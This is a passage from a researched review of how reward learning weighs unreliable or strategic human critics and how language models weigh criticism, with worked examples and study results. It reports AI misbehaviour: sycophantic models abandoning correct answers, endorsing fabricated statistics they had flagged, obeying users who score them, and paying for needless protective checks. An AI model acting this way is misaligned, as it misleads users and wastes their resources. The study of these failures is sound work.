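Members of a file-sharing network can base their trust in each other on whether the files they downloaded were genuine. Among poets, trust may rest only on one poet liking another's taste. Such trust is the indirect calibration that Goldman describes, and it has the same risk of shared blind spots. The algorithm also uses one number for how well someone judges poems and how well they judge critics, though these are different abilities.

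### Critics who want influence

Once a critic's judgements affect its weight, it has a reason to misreport them. Roughgarden and Schrijvers point out that experts already misreport for other reasons. Some weather forecasters report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because the public dislikes unexpected rain.

The way a learner measures loss can encourage critics to misreport their beliefs. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between a critic's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a book wins a prize and 0 if it doesn't. A critic who thinks the book has a 49% chance expects a loss of 0.4998 if she reports 49%, but only 0.49 if she reports zero. If a second critic is certain that the book will win, their honest reports would average 74.5%, but the learner receives a zero and a one and has to break a tie.

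Squaring the difference removes this incentive. If the critic believes the chance is b and reports p, her expected loss is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which is smallest when p equals b.

That is enough if critics care about their raw weight, but influence depends on a critic's share of the total. Freeman and colleagues show that this gives critics a new reason to misreport. Suppose ten critics have equal weight and η is 0.5. One critic thinks the book has an even chance, and the other nine say zero. Under a standard version of multiplicative weights with squared loss, her best report is about 62%. If the book wins, the other nine lose much of their weight, so a good score raises her share more than it would if the book lost. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) also attributes the problem to the fact that the total weight depends on the outcome. Hao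 and Duan's proof that raters will be honest doesn't address it, because they assume that raters want a high raw weight.

Freeman and colleagues solve the problem by updating the shares directly:

share ← share × (1 − η(own loss − average loss)),

where the average counts each critic's loss in proportion to their share. If two critics have equal shares and losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, and with η at 0.5 the shares become 55% and 45%. A critic's new share now falls in a straight line as her loss rises, so reducing her expected loss is the best she can do. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) restricts itself to linear rules for the same reason. Regret under Freeman and colleagues' rule is at most 2√(T ln K), or less than 0.1 per judgement with ten critics and 1,000 outcomes. The proof of honesty covers critics who care only about their influence in the next round. For critics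 who plan further ahead, they offer another honest method, but the evidence that its average regret shrinks comes from simulations.

These rules reward critics for forecasting honestly, but a critic's forecast may differ from her own opinion. A critic whose weight depends on predicting prizes should name the book she expects the jury to choose, even if she thinks the jury is wrong. The developer would have to ask her separately which book she thinks is better, and couldn't use the prize to score that answer.

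Other critics may care less about their standing than about what the model does. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study critics who misreport their preferences to pull the model towards what they want. They prove that, in the worst case, one such critic can make the result of an existing method almost as bad as possible for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. Critics can also manipulate the max-min rule, which protects the least satisfied group.

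A method is strategyproof if no critic can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k critics, such a method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average benefit, however much data it has. This is because, by a classic theorem about voting, a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed critic or always choose between the same two options.

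One proposed compromise is nearly strategyproof. It estimates how much each critic values each feature, then uses the median for each feature. Suppose three critics value strangeness at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the third claims to value it at 9, the mean rises from 0.5 to 3.2 but the median stays at 0.4. The guarantee assumes that the model can vary its features independently. This is doubtful in writing, because making a poem stranger often makes it less clear.

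The median also conflicts with selective trust because it limits how far any one critic can move the result. This limit protects against a critic who exaggerates, but it applies equally to one with exceptional judgement. If a developer gives her more weight because of her record, she can move the result further whether or not she is honest.

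## Can trust vary by subject, and can the learner choose whom to ask?

An editor may have a fine ear for dialogue and still miss obvious holes in a plot. A method with a fixed reliability per critic gives her one β for everything she judges. A learner can instead let β depend on the comparison, x:

P(critic prefers A to B) = σ(β(x) × (r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose her β is 2 for dialogue and 0.2 for plot. When one text is a point better than the other, she picks it 88% of the time if they differ in dialogue, but only 55% of the time if they differ in plot. If she judges equal numbers of each, the best single β is about 0.92, which is less than half her β for dialogue and more than four times her β for plot. A second editor with the opposite strengths would get the same 0.92. When the two disagree about dialogue, a learner with fixed reliabilities would weight them equally. A learner with the correct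 β(x) would follow the first editor and be right 86% of the time.

### The extra data

If trust varies by subject, the learner has to know what each comparison is about as well as who judged it. It also needs more votes, because each new subject splits a critic's record further. If one subject takes about a hundred test questions per critic, five subjects take five hundred. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes earlier data-labelling methods that limited the number of votes needed by estimating one value for each annotator on each topic. Another method in the survey allows for annotators who improve by learning from better ones, and whose old votes therefore understate their current skill.

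Letting β vary by subject also makes the problem of direction worse. If every comparison stays within one subject, the learner can reverse all the dialogue scores and every critic's β for dialogue, leave plot alone, and still predict the votes equally well. The developer therefore needs an anchor for each subject. These votes also don't determine how many points of plot a point of dialogue is worth. Comparisons that cross subjects could link the two scales, but they need critics who are good at both.

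Critics may also want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify different types of annotator, and that this requires rankings of three or more answers. A ranking ties several judgements to one person. Labelling many comparisons with the same annotator's ID may serve a similar purpose.

### Four simulated specialists

Daniels-Koch and Freedman introduced to RLHF the idea that a critic's reliability can vary by subject. They knew of no earlier RLHF work on choosing which critic to ask. Their example is a summarisation project in which some raters had trained on Reddit posts and others on CNN articles.

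Their experiment used four simulated critics, each reliable about one region of a robot's behaviour. In the simplest case, g gives a clip's position on a single scale, c is the centre of a critic's specialism, and b controls how quickly expertise fades:

β = exp(−b² × [(g(A) − c)² + (g(B) − c)²]).

If b is 1 and the critics' centres are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, a critic comparing two clips at her own centre has a β of 1. When one clip is at 0 and the other is at 3, the highest β of any critic is 0.007, so all four would be guessing.

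The learner was PEBBLE, the method TriTrust later built on. It asked either a random critic or the one with the highest β for that pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman also varied how the learner chose the clips. It could pick pairs that several copies of the reward model scored differently, pairs of similar clips within one specialism, or pairs that did well on both criteria. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation.

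| Critic asked | Pairs chosen | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disputed | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disputed | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similar | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the right specialist made a large difference in walking. In pole balancing, the runs varied so much that the improvement from 396 to 756 is only about 1.7 times its standard error. Choosing similar clips seems to have hurt performance there, perhaps because the learner learns little from near-identical clips.

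The experiment gave the learner each critic's true β, which no developer would have. The results therefore show how much perfect knowledge of the critics' specialisms could help. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest estimating β from how a critic's answers vary across similar questions, or training a second network to predict it. Their early attempts suggested this would be hard.

### Estimating expertise with the scores

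Czempin and colleagues try to estimate β in *Improving reward learning by estimating annotator expertise*. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, the method trains a neural reward model together with a β for each annotator, which can vary with the situation. It learns from a fixed set of comparisons about one-off decisions, so the model's behaviour doesn't affect what annotators see next.

The main version assumes that no annotator systematically opposes the intended standard, so β can't fall below zero. This changes the two-poem example, because neither group's votes can be treated as reversed. Either A is better and the ten experts are guessing, or B is better and the ninety general judges are guessing. If everyone votes once, treating the experts as guessers lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 2.7, while treating the general judges as guessers lowers it by about 1.8. The best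 fit therefore puts B higher. The experts prevail because they are more consistent, so ten people who reliably picked the longer poem would prevail too. Training could still settle on A if it starts by trusting everyone equally, because the pooled votes favour A.

Czempin and colleagues also use a small set of trusted judgements to choose among versions of the model saved during training. If some versions rank poems as the experts do and others as the crowd does, a few trusted judgements can be enough to choose between them. This doesn't help if every saved version ranks poems as the crowd does. The trusted judgements also have to cover each subject, since judgements about dialogue won't reveal that a version is wrong about plot.

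Reliability-aware preference learning (RAPL) accounts for how well a critic can judge a given question. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it estimates the reliability of each judgement and weights the reward model's training accordingly. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model with the same aim. The paper starts from the premise that raters often reward length or agreement because they lack the knowledge or time to check facts.

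Suppose raters who can't easily check two answers prefer the accurate one 55% of the time. With β at 1, a reward model assigns accuracy a value of 0.2 points. Lowering β to 0.2, to allow for the difficulty of the question, raises that value to a full point from the same votes. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* similarly reports that, where annotators were likely to be unreliable, its models gave more value to factuality than existing methods did. But raters who could judge accuracy well and hardly cared about it would produce the same 55%, so the developer needs separate evidence that the question was hard. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, makes a related change to direct preference optimization by letting the chance of a reversed vote depend on the comparison.

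### Acting or asking

A learner that knows its critics differ can choose which of them to consult, and whether a question is worth its price. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, turn this into a problem they call the Hidden Utility Bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a player chooses repeatedly among several arms and learns from the payouts. Here the player never sees the payouts. The problem works as follows:

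1. There are several kinds of item, each with a value that the critics can judge but the learner can't see.
2. Each arm produces items at random, in proportions that the learner doesn't know.
3. The critics all have the same values in mind, but each has a different β and a different price.
4. On each turn the learner either pulls an arm or asks a critic. If it pulls an arm, it sees the item and collects the hidden value. If it asks, it pays the critic and hears which of two randomly chosen items the critic prefers.

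The aim is to collect as much value as possible over time, with earlier value counting for more.

In their main example, a system recommends conferences to a doctoral student and can ask professors which types of paper are relevant to her. Application papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The conference ICLR offers 80% application and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. ICML offers 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, they would still rank first, but the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and ICML would be the better choice. The system therefore has to know how much each type is worth, not just how the types rank.

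Suppose this is the system's only uncertainty, and it assigns equal probability to 8 and 6. Always recommending ICLR then earns 5.8 per turn on average, and knowing the answer would raise this to 5.9. A question uses up a turn that would otherwise earn an average of 5.8, so even a question that settled the matter would be worth asking only if more than 58 recommendations followed it.

Freedman and colleagues' solution, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), keeps a probability for each possible set of values and proportions. Before each turn, it simulates many possible futures, then takes the action with the best expected total.

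### Conferences and vaccines

Freedman and colleagues ran ATS 25 times on each of 20 versions of the conference problem, with 1,000 turns per run. Asking any of the three professors was free, and their βs were 0, 0.01 and 50. For comparison, "naive" learners recommended and asked at random for 50, 100 or 200 turns, estimated the values, and then stuck with whichever conference looked best.

ATS earned the most discounted reward and learned the most accurate values. The naive learners that explored for 100 or 200 turns found the best conference about as often as ATS, but lost reward while exploring. A version of ATS that could choose when to ask but not whom usually failed to find the best conference. When Freedman and colleagues had the professors charge fees, raising the fees made ATS ask fewer questions and take longer to settle on a conference.

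However, part of ATS's advantage may come from the naive learners basing their estimates on the middle professor, a poor choice. His β of 0.01 means that when one paper type is worth three points more than another, he picks the better one only 50.75% of the time. The result for random selection has a similar weakness, since two of the three professors were close to useless.

In the second application, the arms were two simulated vaccines and no vaccine, and the "critics" were COVID-19 tests. A symptom survey cost $1.20 and had a β value of 0.36, an antigen test cost $42 and had a β value of 1.32, and a laboratory PCR test cost $62 and had a β value of 2.54. Patients without symptoms had a value of 8, those with a cough had a value of 3, and those with a fever had a value of 0.5.

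ATS identified the better vaccine with few tests, while the naive learners identified it but spent too much on testing. A third method gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone. It never learned which vaccine was better, but it earned slightly more reward on average than ATS, so testing gave no advantage on the measure that ATS was trying to maximise. Freedman and colleagues prefer ATS because a trial also has to identify the best vaccine, but the reward didn't include that goal.

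The method is also hard to scale. It requires the possible values to be few enough to assign a probability to each, which isn't the case for a language model's reward. Freedman and colleagues suggest approximations, such as training several reward models and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty, but they call this a significant engineering challenge.

### When mistakes are informative

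The most accurate professor's choices couldn't have shown whether application papers were worth 8 or 6, because with a β of 50 he prefers them to benchmark papers, worth 5, practically every time in either case. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less reliable critic can be more useful for this kind of question, because her occasional mistakes show how close two options are in value.

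| Critic's β | Prefers application papers if they are worth 6 | Prefers application papers if they are worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 50.75% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the critic with a β of 1 makes ten independent comparisons and prefers the benchmark papers in three. That result is about 29 times as likely if application papers are worth 6 as if they are worth 8. If she prefers the application papers all ten times, the result is about 14 times as likely if they are worth 8 as if they are worth 6. The professor with a β of 0.01 makes many mistakes, but their frequency hardly depends on the gap in value between the papers, so separating the two cases by two standard errors would take about 40,000 of his answers.

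This works because the learner already knows which type is better. Barnett and colleagues calculated the most informative β for a range of starting beliefs. When the learner had no idea which option was better, or was very unsure of the size of the gap, the most reliable critic was the best to ask. When the learner was fairly confident which option was better and had a narrow range of possible gaps, the best critic sometimes had a β of only about 1.

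They tested this on invented restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. The learner had to work out how much each feature mattered by asking 21 simulated critics, with β values spread evenly from 0 to 4. Before each of 100 questions, it calculated which critic's answer would improve its estimates most. Over 100 repetitions, this method did better than always asking the most reliable critic, asking one at random, or always asking the critic with a β of 1. The learner tended to start with reliable critics, who showed it which restaurants were better, and moved to less reliable ones as it began to measure how far apart the restaurants were in quality.

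The same reasoning could apply to writing. Any competent editor may agree that a striking image improves a poem and an obscure line weakens it. To weigh one against the other, a model needs to know how large each effect is. If an editor always makes the same choice between two close versions, the model can learn which is better but not by how much.

### Do real critics make this kind of mistake?

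The argument assumes that a critic makes fewer mistakes as the gap between two options grows, and that the learner knows how quickly the mistakes decline. Suppose a critic always knows which option is better but clicks the wrong button 20% of the time. She will choose the better option in 80% of comparisons, however large the gap is. A learner that assumes the usual formula with a β of 1 will conclude that the gap is 1.39 points, whether the true gap is one point or three.

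Real critics probably meet the assumption in part, since large differences are easier to notice than small ones. But the learner needs to know exactly how mistakes depend on the size of the difference, and some human errors don't come from close choices at all, such as when a rater gives the same reply very different scores on different occasions. A reader who sees the same two poems again may remember her first answer and repeat it, which would make a close choice look like a clear one.

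Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreement comes from differences in taste. These differences also cause an error when the learner combines several people's votes, because a group that is firmly divided over two poems can look like one that finds them almost equal. Barnett and colleagues and Freedman and colleagues both assume that the critics share one set of values, and leave conflicting tastes to other work.

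Barnett and colleagues also gave the learner each critic's β. Freedman and colleagues propose estimating it by asking every critic to make the same comparison. A critic's estimated β is the log-odds that she chooses the better item, which is also how votes were weighted earlier. The estimates share one scale because every critic judges the same gap. The developer has to know which item is better, so this method needs an anchor too. In a simulated test with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which Freedman and colleagues consider accurate. That is a typical error of about 0.25, or 25 times the smaller β. *REALM* had a similar weakness. In its tests with more than two possible labels, its estimates ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for good annotators, whose true reliability was 0.9, and from 0 to 0.26 for bad ones, whose true reliability was 0.1. These errors matter because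 a learner can use weak critics' mistakes to measure a gap only if it knows how weak the critics are.

### From simulated critics to human experts

The 2022 experiment with specialists and the two studies of choosing whom to ask all used simulated critics instead of human experts. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared simulated critics with people in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* and concluded that simulated critics are good enough for developing methods. However, human feedback gave better performance early in training, and simulated feedback gave better performance at the end.

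An older paper on labelling, *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014), tested ways of choosing which worker to ask next, using both simulated workers and real ones on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Two randomly chosen workers labelled every item at the start, which gave the learner some overlapping labels to judge them by. The paper reports that estimating workers' expertise well mattered more for finding the right labels than estimating how hard each item was. But the researchers could check the answers of these ordinary online workers, whereas a test with editors would have no correct answers to check against for most of its questions.

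In practice, developers often use credentials to decide who should judge what. Pota reports in *Expertise as Proxy* that developers and the platforms that supply raters define experts as people with a master's degree or doctorate in the relevant field. He interviewed such raters and argues that in fields where people don't agree on one answer, such as the humanities, the credential helps make a chosen answer look legitimate. He also finds that the platforms are opaque about how they assign expert status. A degree in literature is at best a rough guide to β(x), because it doesn't show whether someone is better at judging dialogue or plot.

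Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may track seniority, education or cultural background, so a learner that chooses critics by these estimates may rarely ask some groups. Prices can have the same effect if experts from privileged groups charge more. If the learner underestimates a critic's β by chance, it will ask that critic few questions and gather little evidence to correct the mistake. Freedman and colleagues suggest checking the estimates for demographic bias and placing fairness limits on how the learner distributes its questions.

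## Can a language model weigh the criticism it is given?

Once trained, a language model can judge criticism without a separate β for each critic. Suppose one reader says the second stanza of its poem is obscure, and another calls that stanza the best part. The model has to decide what to change, if anything. Most experiments on this subject use questions with known answers so that researchers can check whether a change was an improvement.

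### Wrong criticism and right criticism

Researchers often use a model's flip rate, the share of answers it changes when challenged, to measure how easily it gives way. The flip rate doesn't distinguish corrections from new errors. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, and each changes 20 answers after a challenge, for a flip rate of 20%. If the first corrects 20 wrong answers and the second abandons 20 correct ones, the first ends with 80 right and the second with 40.

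Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object to the flip rate for this reason. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models. In each, a model committed to an answer and then received one scripted line from a user. A matched control omitted that line. One model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. The wording also mattered. The models that changed their answers most when a user asserted the opposite answer were not generally the ones that did so most when a user only expressed doubt.

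*Not One Belief* (2026) found that, on short factual questions, the alternative answer a user proposes accounts for almost all of a challenge's persuasive effect. Challenges that proposed no alternative made models drop correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), however, reports that such challenges can prompt useful self-correction if the model can reason before it replies. The results may differ because of the tasks, since more reasoning can help a model correct a calculation but can't supply a date it never learned.

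Giving reasons can also make bad criticism more persuasive. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models three forms of wrong suggestion on probability problems. Those with a misleading justification cut performance by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two.

Models sometimes fail to use correct criticism too. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the right answer to each problem, and the full solution where one existed. GPT-4.1 mini then explained a second model's mistakes to it without revealing the answer, and the second model could try up to ten times. Claude 3.7 and three Llama models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On competition mathematics, the best of them finished 15–25% below the score they could have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions,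 models often stuck with an option after being told it was wrong. Explanations still helped. With them, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the competition problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

Newer models have since replaced these, but *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) also found that GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models made limited use of a teacher's comments over several turns. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) is more encouraging. It planted faults in answers and asked models to improve the answers. A large model fixed 70% of the faults without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without feedback and 53% with it. Feedback therefore reduced the number of unfixed faults by 63% for the large model and 36% for the small one.

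### How stated credentials sway a model

A model that can't check a criticism may rely on who made it. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) attributed right and wrong answers to endorsers with different levels of expertise. The models' accuracy rose or fell in proportion to the endorser's expertise. When a highly qualified endorser backed a wrong answer, models changed their own answers more often and became more confident in the mistake. Models that reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as the others.

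Deferring to experts isn't a fault in itself, since a doctor's opinion on a medical question usually is evidence. An experiment that makes experts wrong on purpose will penalise a sensible habit. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) provides a stricter test, because the prompt says how reliable the source is. Two models, Gemma and Qwen, answered questions with four options after reading which option a predictor had chosen and how often it was right. If the predictor is right with probability q and spreads its mistakes evenly, its choice should multiply the odds on that option by

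3q / (1 − q).

At q = 25%, which is chance, the result is 1 and the advice should change nothing. At q = 0, the model should rule out the predictor's choice. Both models moved towards that choice in both cases, and they moved further when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%. In the terms used for reward models, they gave some weight to a critic with a β of zero and treated a critic with a negative β as if its β were positive.

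Language models can give a speaker's credentials different weight on different subjects. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models obscure, deliberately meaningless statements and attributed them to a scientist or a spiritual leader. The models found the spiritual leader more credible in ten of twelve comparisons when the statements used New Age wording, and the scientist more credible in ten of twelve when they used the vocabulary of physics. The models seem to vary their trust by subject, as a writer should with an editor who has a good ear for dialogue. But the study used only two statements of each kind, and none of them deserved to be believed, whoever the speaker was.

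A model weighing several reviews at once may also miss faults that it would catch in a single review. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that six models reliably detected fabricated statistics when examining them in isolation, but accepted them when weighing several sources together. Sometimes a model flagged the fabrication in its reasoning and still endorsed the source.

### Learning who has been right before

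Developmental psychologists, including Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris, have studied how young children use a speaker's past accuracy. In the basic design, a preschooler watches two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two people then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and the researcher notes which name the child accepts. Preschoolers tend to accept the name from the person who was right before.

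The child can score the two speakers without outside help because she already knows what a ball is called. She uses her knowledge of familiar objects to decide which speaker to trust in a case she can't check. By age four, according to Guan, children can also tell which of two imperfect speakers is right more often.

Guan built a version for language models. Each week, two villagers, Oren and Teo, forecast which of two things a river would do. A log listed 20 weeks of forecasts and outcomes, in which one villager was right 18 times and the other 10. All six models chose to consult the better forecaster in at least 96% of trials. They also rated a new river forecast as more likely when he endorsed it than when the other villager did, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the records, taken at face value, would justify a gap of 40 points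 (90% against 50%), so some models made much less use of the evidence than they could have.

The second part of the experiment tested how far this trust extends. The villagers offered explanations of other events, such as a fever caused by conditions in the goat pens or by the spirits of a burial ground. Five models gave natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credence when the better forecaster endorsed them, but spiritual ones at most 6 points more. The sixth, Llama 3.3, barely extended its trust to either kind. It is doubtful that skill at forecasting a river carries over to explaining a fever. A developer would similarly have to decide whether to trust a critic with a good record on plot who now comments on rhythm.

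Using a record well also means knowing when checking is worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 invented collaborations. In each, a model decided at three stages whether to rely on a partner, check the partner's work or help. The prompts gave the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

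The models' mistakes often looked like caution. In one scenario, a test of a junior colleague cost 0.30 and would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, but six of the seven models bought it. In another, the best policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Both models responded to the partner's record but paid for too much protection each time.

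### Training a model to hold or change its answer

Training a model only to resist persuasion could make it reject good advice too. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) therefore uses dialogues in which one model tries to talk another into either a better answer or a worse one. It compares different ways each dialogue could have gone and trains the model to prefer accepting good persuasion and resisting bad persuasion.

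Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, use reinforcement learning for a similar purpose. A model answers a science question, receives a comment that opposes, questions or supports its answer, and answers again. The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

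If the first answer is right with probability p and the best alternative with probability a, keeping the first answer earns an average of 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p), and switching earns a − p − 0.1(1 − p − a). Switching is better when 1.1a > 1.6p, so the alternative has to be about 1.45 times as likely to be right as the first answer. A reward for the final answer alone would favour switching whenever a exceeded p. The scheme therefore teaches the model to change its answer only when the alternative is substantially more likely to be right.

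This training raised average accuracy after criticism on three sets of science questions from 38.15% to 51.49% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 45.40% to 55.59% for a 9-billion-parameter model. Rewarding only the final answer barely improved the larger model's accuracy.

Criticism now led the smaller model to correct 19% of answers on average, up from 0.3%, but it also led the model to change 5.5% from right to wrong, up from 1.4%. In the larger model, reward training had reduced the share changed from right to wrong from 2.68% to 1.68%. Xu and colleagues then added a second model that considers the candidate answers and picks a final one. That share rose to 4.58%, while corrections rose from 8.11% to 13.54%. The second model may therefore also explain the smaller model's additional errors, and some of the total gain may come from this extra attempt at the question.

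The comments in *ReCrit* contain no information about the question the model is answering. A model trained on them learns the useful habit of ignoring a critic's tone and rechecking its own work, but it does not learn to tell an informed critic from an ignorant one.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tried to train that ability. Their models saw two peers' answers to five past questions and then to a new one. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The history, as the paper defines it, leaves out the correct answers, so the model has to work out who was right, as the child does with familiar objects. The researchers rewarded correct final answers, then changed the peers' behaviour in the test. The table shows the accuracy of a small Qwen model on mathematics problems.

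| What the peers supplied | Same peers as in training | Peers swap reliability | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |

If the model had relied on the peer with the better record, swapping the two peers should have sharply reduced its accuracy. Accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that the model mostly ignored the record and picked whichever current answer looked better. It had also stopped working independently. When both peers' answers were wrong, it solved 5.4% of the problems, while the same model trained without peers solved 64.9%.

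Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first reads only the history, describes each peer and names the more reliable one, which earns it a separate reward. It then sees the new question along with its own notes. This raised accuracy to 81.1% with answers only and to 100% with reasoning, although, judging by the percentages, the test probably had only a few dozen problems. Adding the naming reward without splitting the task made the results worse, because the model could guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

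The two-step method also made models accept a trusted peer's mistakes. In a later test, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% when the peers swapped roles. The researchers could reward the model for naming the reliable peer only because they knew which peer was reliable.

### Rewarding critics by the revision

A developer who doesn't know which critic is reliable could let the work decide. Suppose critics X and Y give a model conflicting notes on a draft, and the model follows X with probability p. It revises the draft many times, and the revisions that follow X earn an average reward of 0.7, compared with 0.4 for Y. A basic reinforcement learning step then raises the log-odds of following X by the learning rate times

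p(1 − p)(0.7 − 0.4).

At p = 0.5 this is 0.075 times the learning rate. If the difference persists, X's influence keeps growing, much as it would under multiplicative weights. The model can also write one version with the advice and one without it, which gives it an advantage over an artist, who never sees how the work would have turned out without the advice.

This comparison works well for code. *ExecuCritic* (2026) gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise, and trains a critic alongside the model that writes the code. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model solved 7.88% of a set of programming problems on its first attempt. One round of advice from a trained critic raised this to 11.76%, and three rounds raised it to 15.15%. Tests can miss bugs, but their results don't depend on how convincing the critic sounds.

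Even with a reliable score, a better revision doesn't prove that the advice helped, because a capable model may ignore a useless note and improve the draft anyway. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for writing tasks, where no test exists to check the result. An AI judge reads the instructions, the draft, the critique and the revision. It then gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer model followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

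The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the same model revises the draft once for each critique. Training subtracts the average of the four scores from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation. If the scores are 4, 6, 7 and 7, the average is 6 and the results are about −1.6, 0, 0.8 and 0.8. The critic then becomes less likely to write critiques like the first and more likely to write ones like the last two.

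Kim and colleagues gave different kinds of feedback on the same drafts to see how much the feedback itself contributed. The drafts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a test that a language model scores.

| Feedback on the draft | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| Critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| Large critic without this training | 1.49 |
| Small critic rewarded only for better revisions | 2.11 |
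| Small critic rewarded by the full method | 2.78 |

About a third of the best result would have come from revising without any feedback, and the rest required criticism of that particular text. The large critic had 15 times as many parameters as the small ones but helped less. In separate comparisons, larger critics wrote critiques that a judge preferred, but these did not reliably lead to better revisions. A critic trained for one writer model helped that model more than critics trained for other models did, which fits Harrison and Rouse's finding that useful critics first learned what the makers were trying to do.

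The team also trained the writer model on its successful revisions, and three students compared it with the original on 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote what. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model on 42 prompts and the original on three. Kim and colleagues trained one critic at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can choose between conflicting notes.

### Someone still has to judge the revision

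Suppose critic X tells the model to explain an image in its poem, and critic Y tells it to cut the explanation. A judge who shared the taste of the general readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study would probably give X more influence over time, and one who shared the experts' taste would favour Y. The training would work equally well with either judge, and the developer would still have to choose between them. If the users who write the notes also score the revisions, the model may just learn to obey them, a problem similar to the one OpenAI had when it added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training.

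A judge can say fairly objectively whether the model followed X's note and whether the image is now clearer, but whether its obscurity was a weakness is a matter of taste. Kim and colleagues checked their AI judge against Claude Opus 4.8, and the two picked the same best revision for 89.5% of prompts. This agreement makes it less likely that the results reflect one judge's quirks, but two language models may share a taste that poets don't.

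A developer can instead use a panel of AI judges and learn how much weight to give each one. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicts each judge's reliability on each text, keeps the highest-ranked judges and weights their scores in proportion to their predicted reliability. Reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would give weights of 45%, 30% and 25%. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, estimates the weights without human labels by placing all the texts on one quality scale and measuring how sensitively each judge's ratings follow it. This needs less data than Dawid and Skene's method. Judges given more weight tended to agree better with people. But the scale comes from the judges' own ratings, so the method still needs most of the judges to be reliable.

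Weighting the judges also helps little when they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on questions with known answers, including whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors under the formula for correlated critics. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights.
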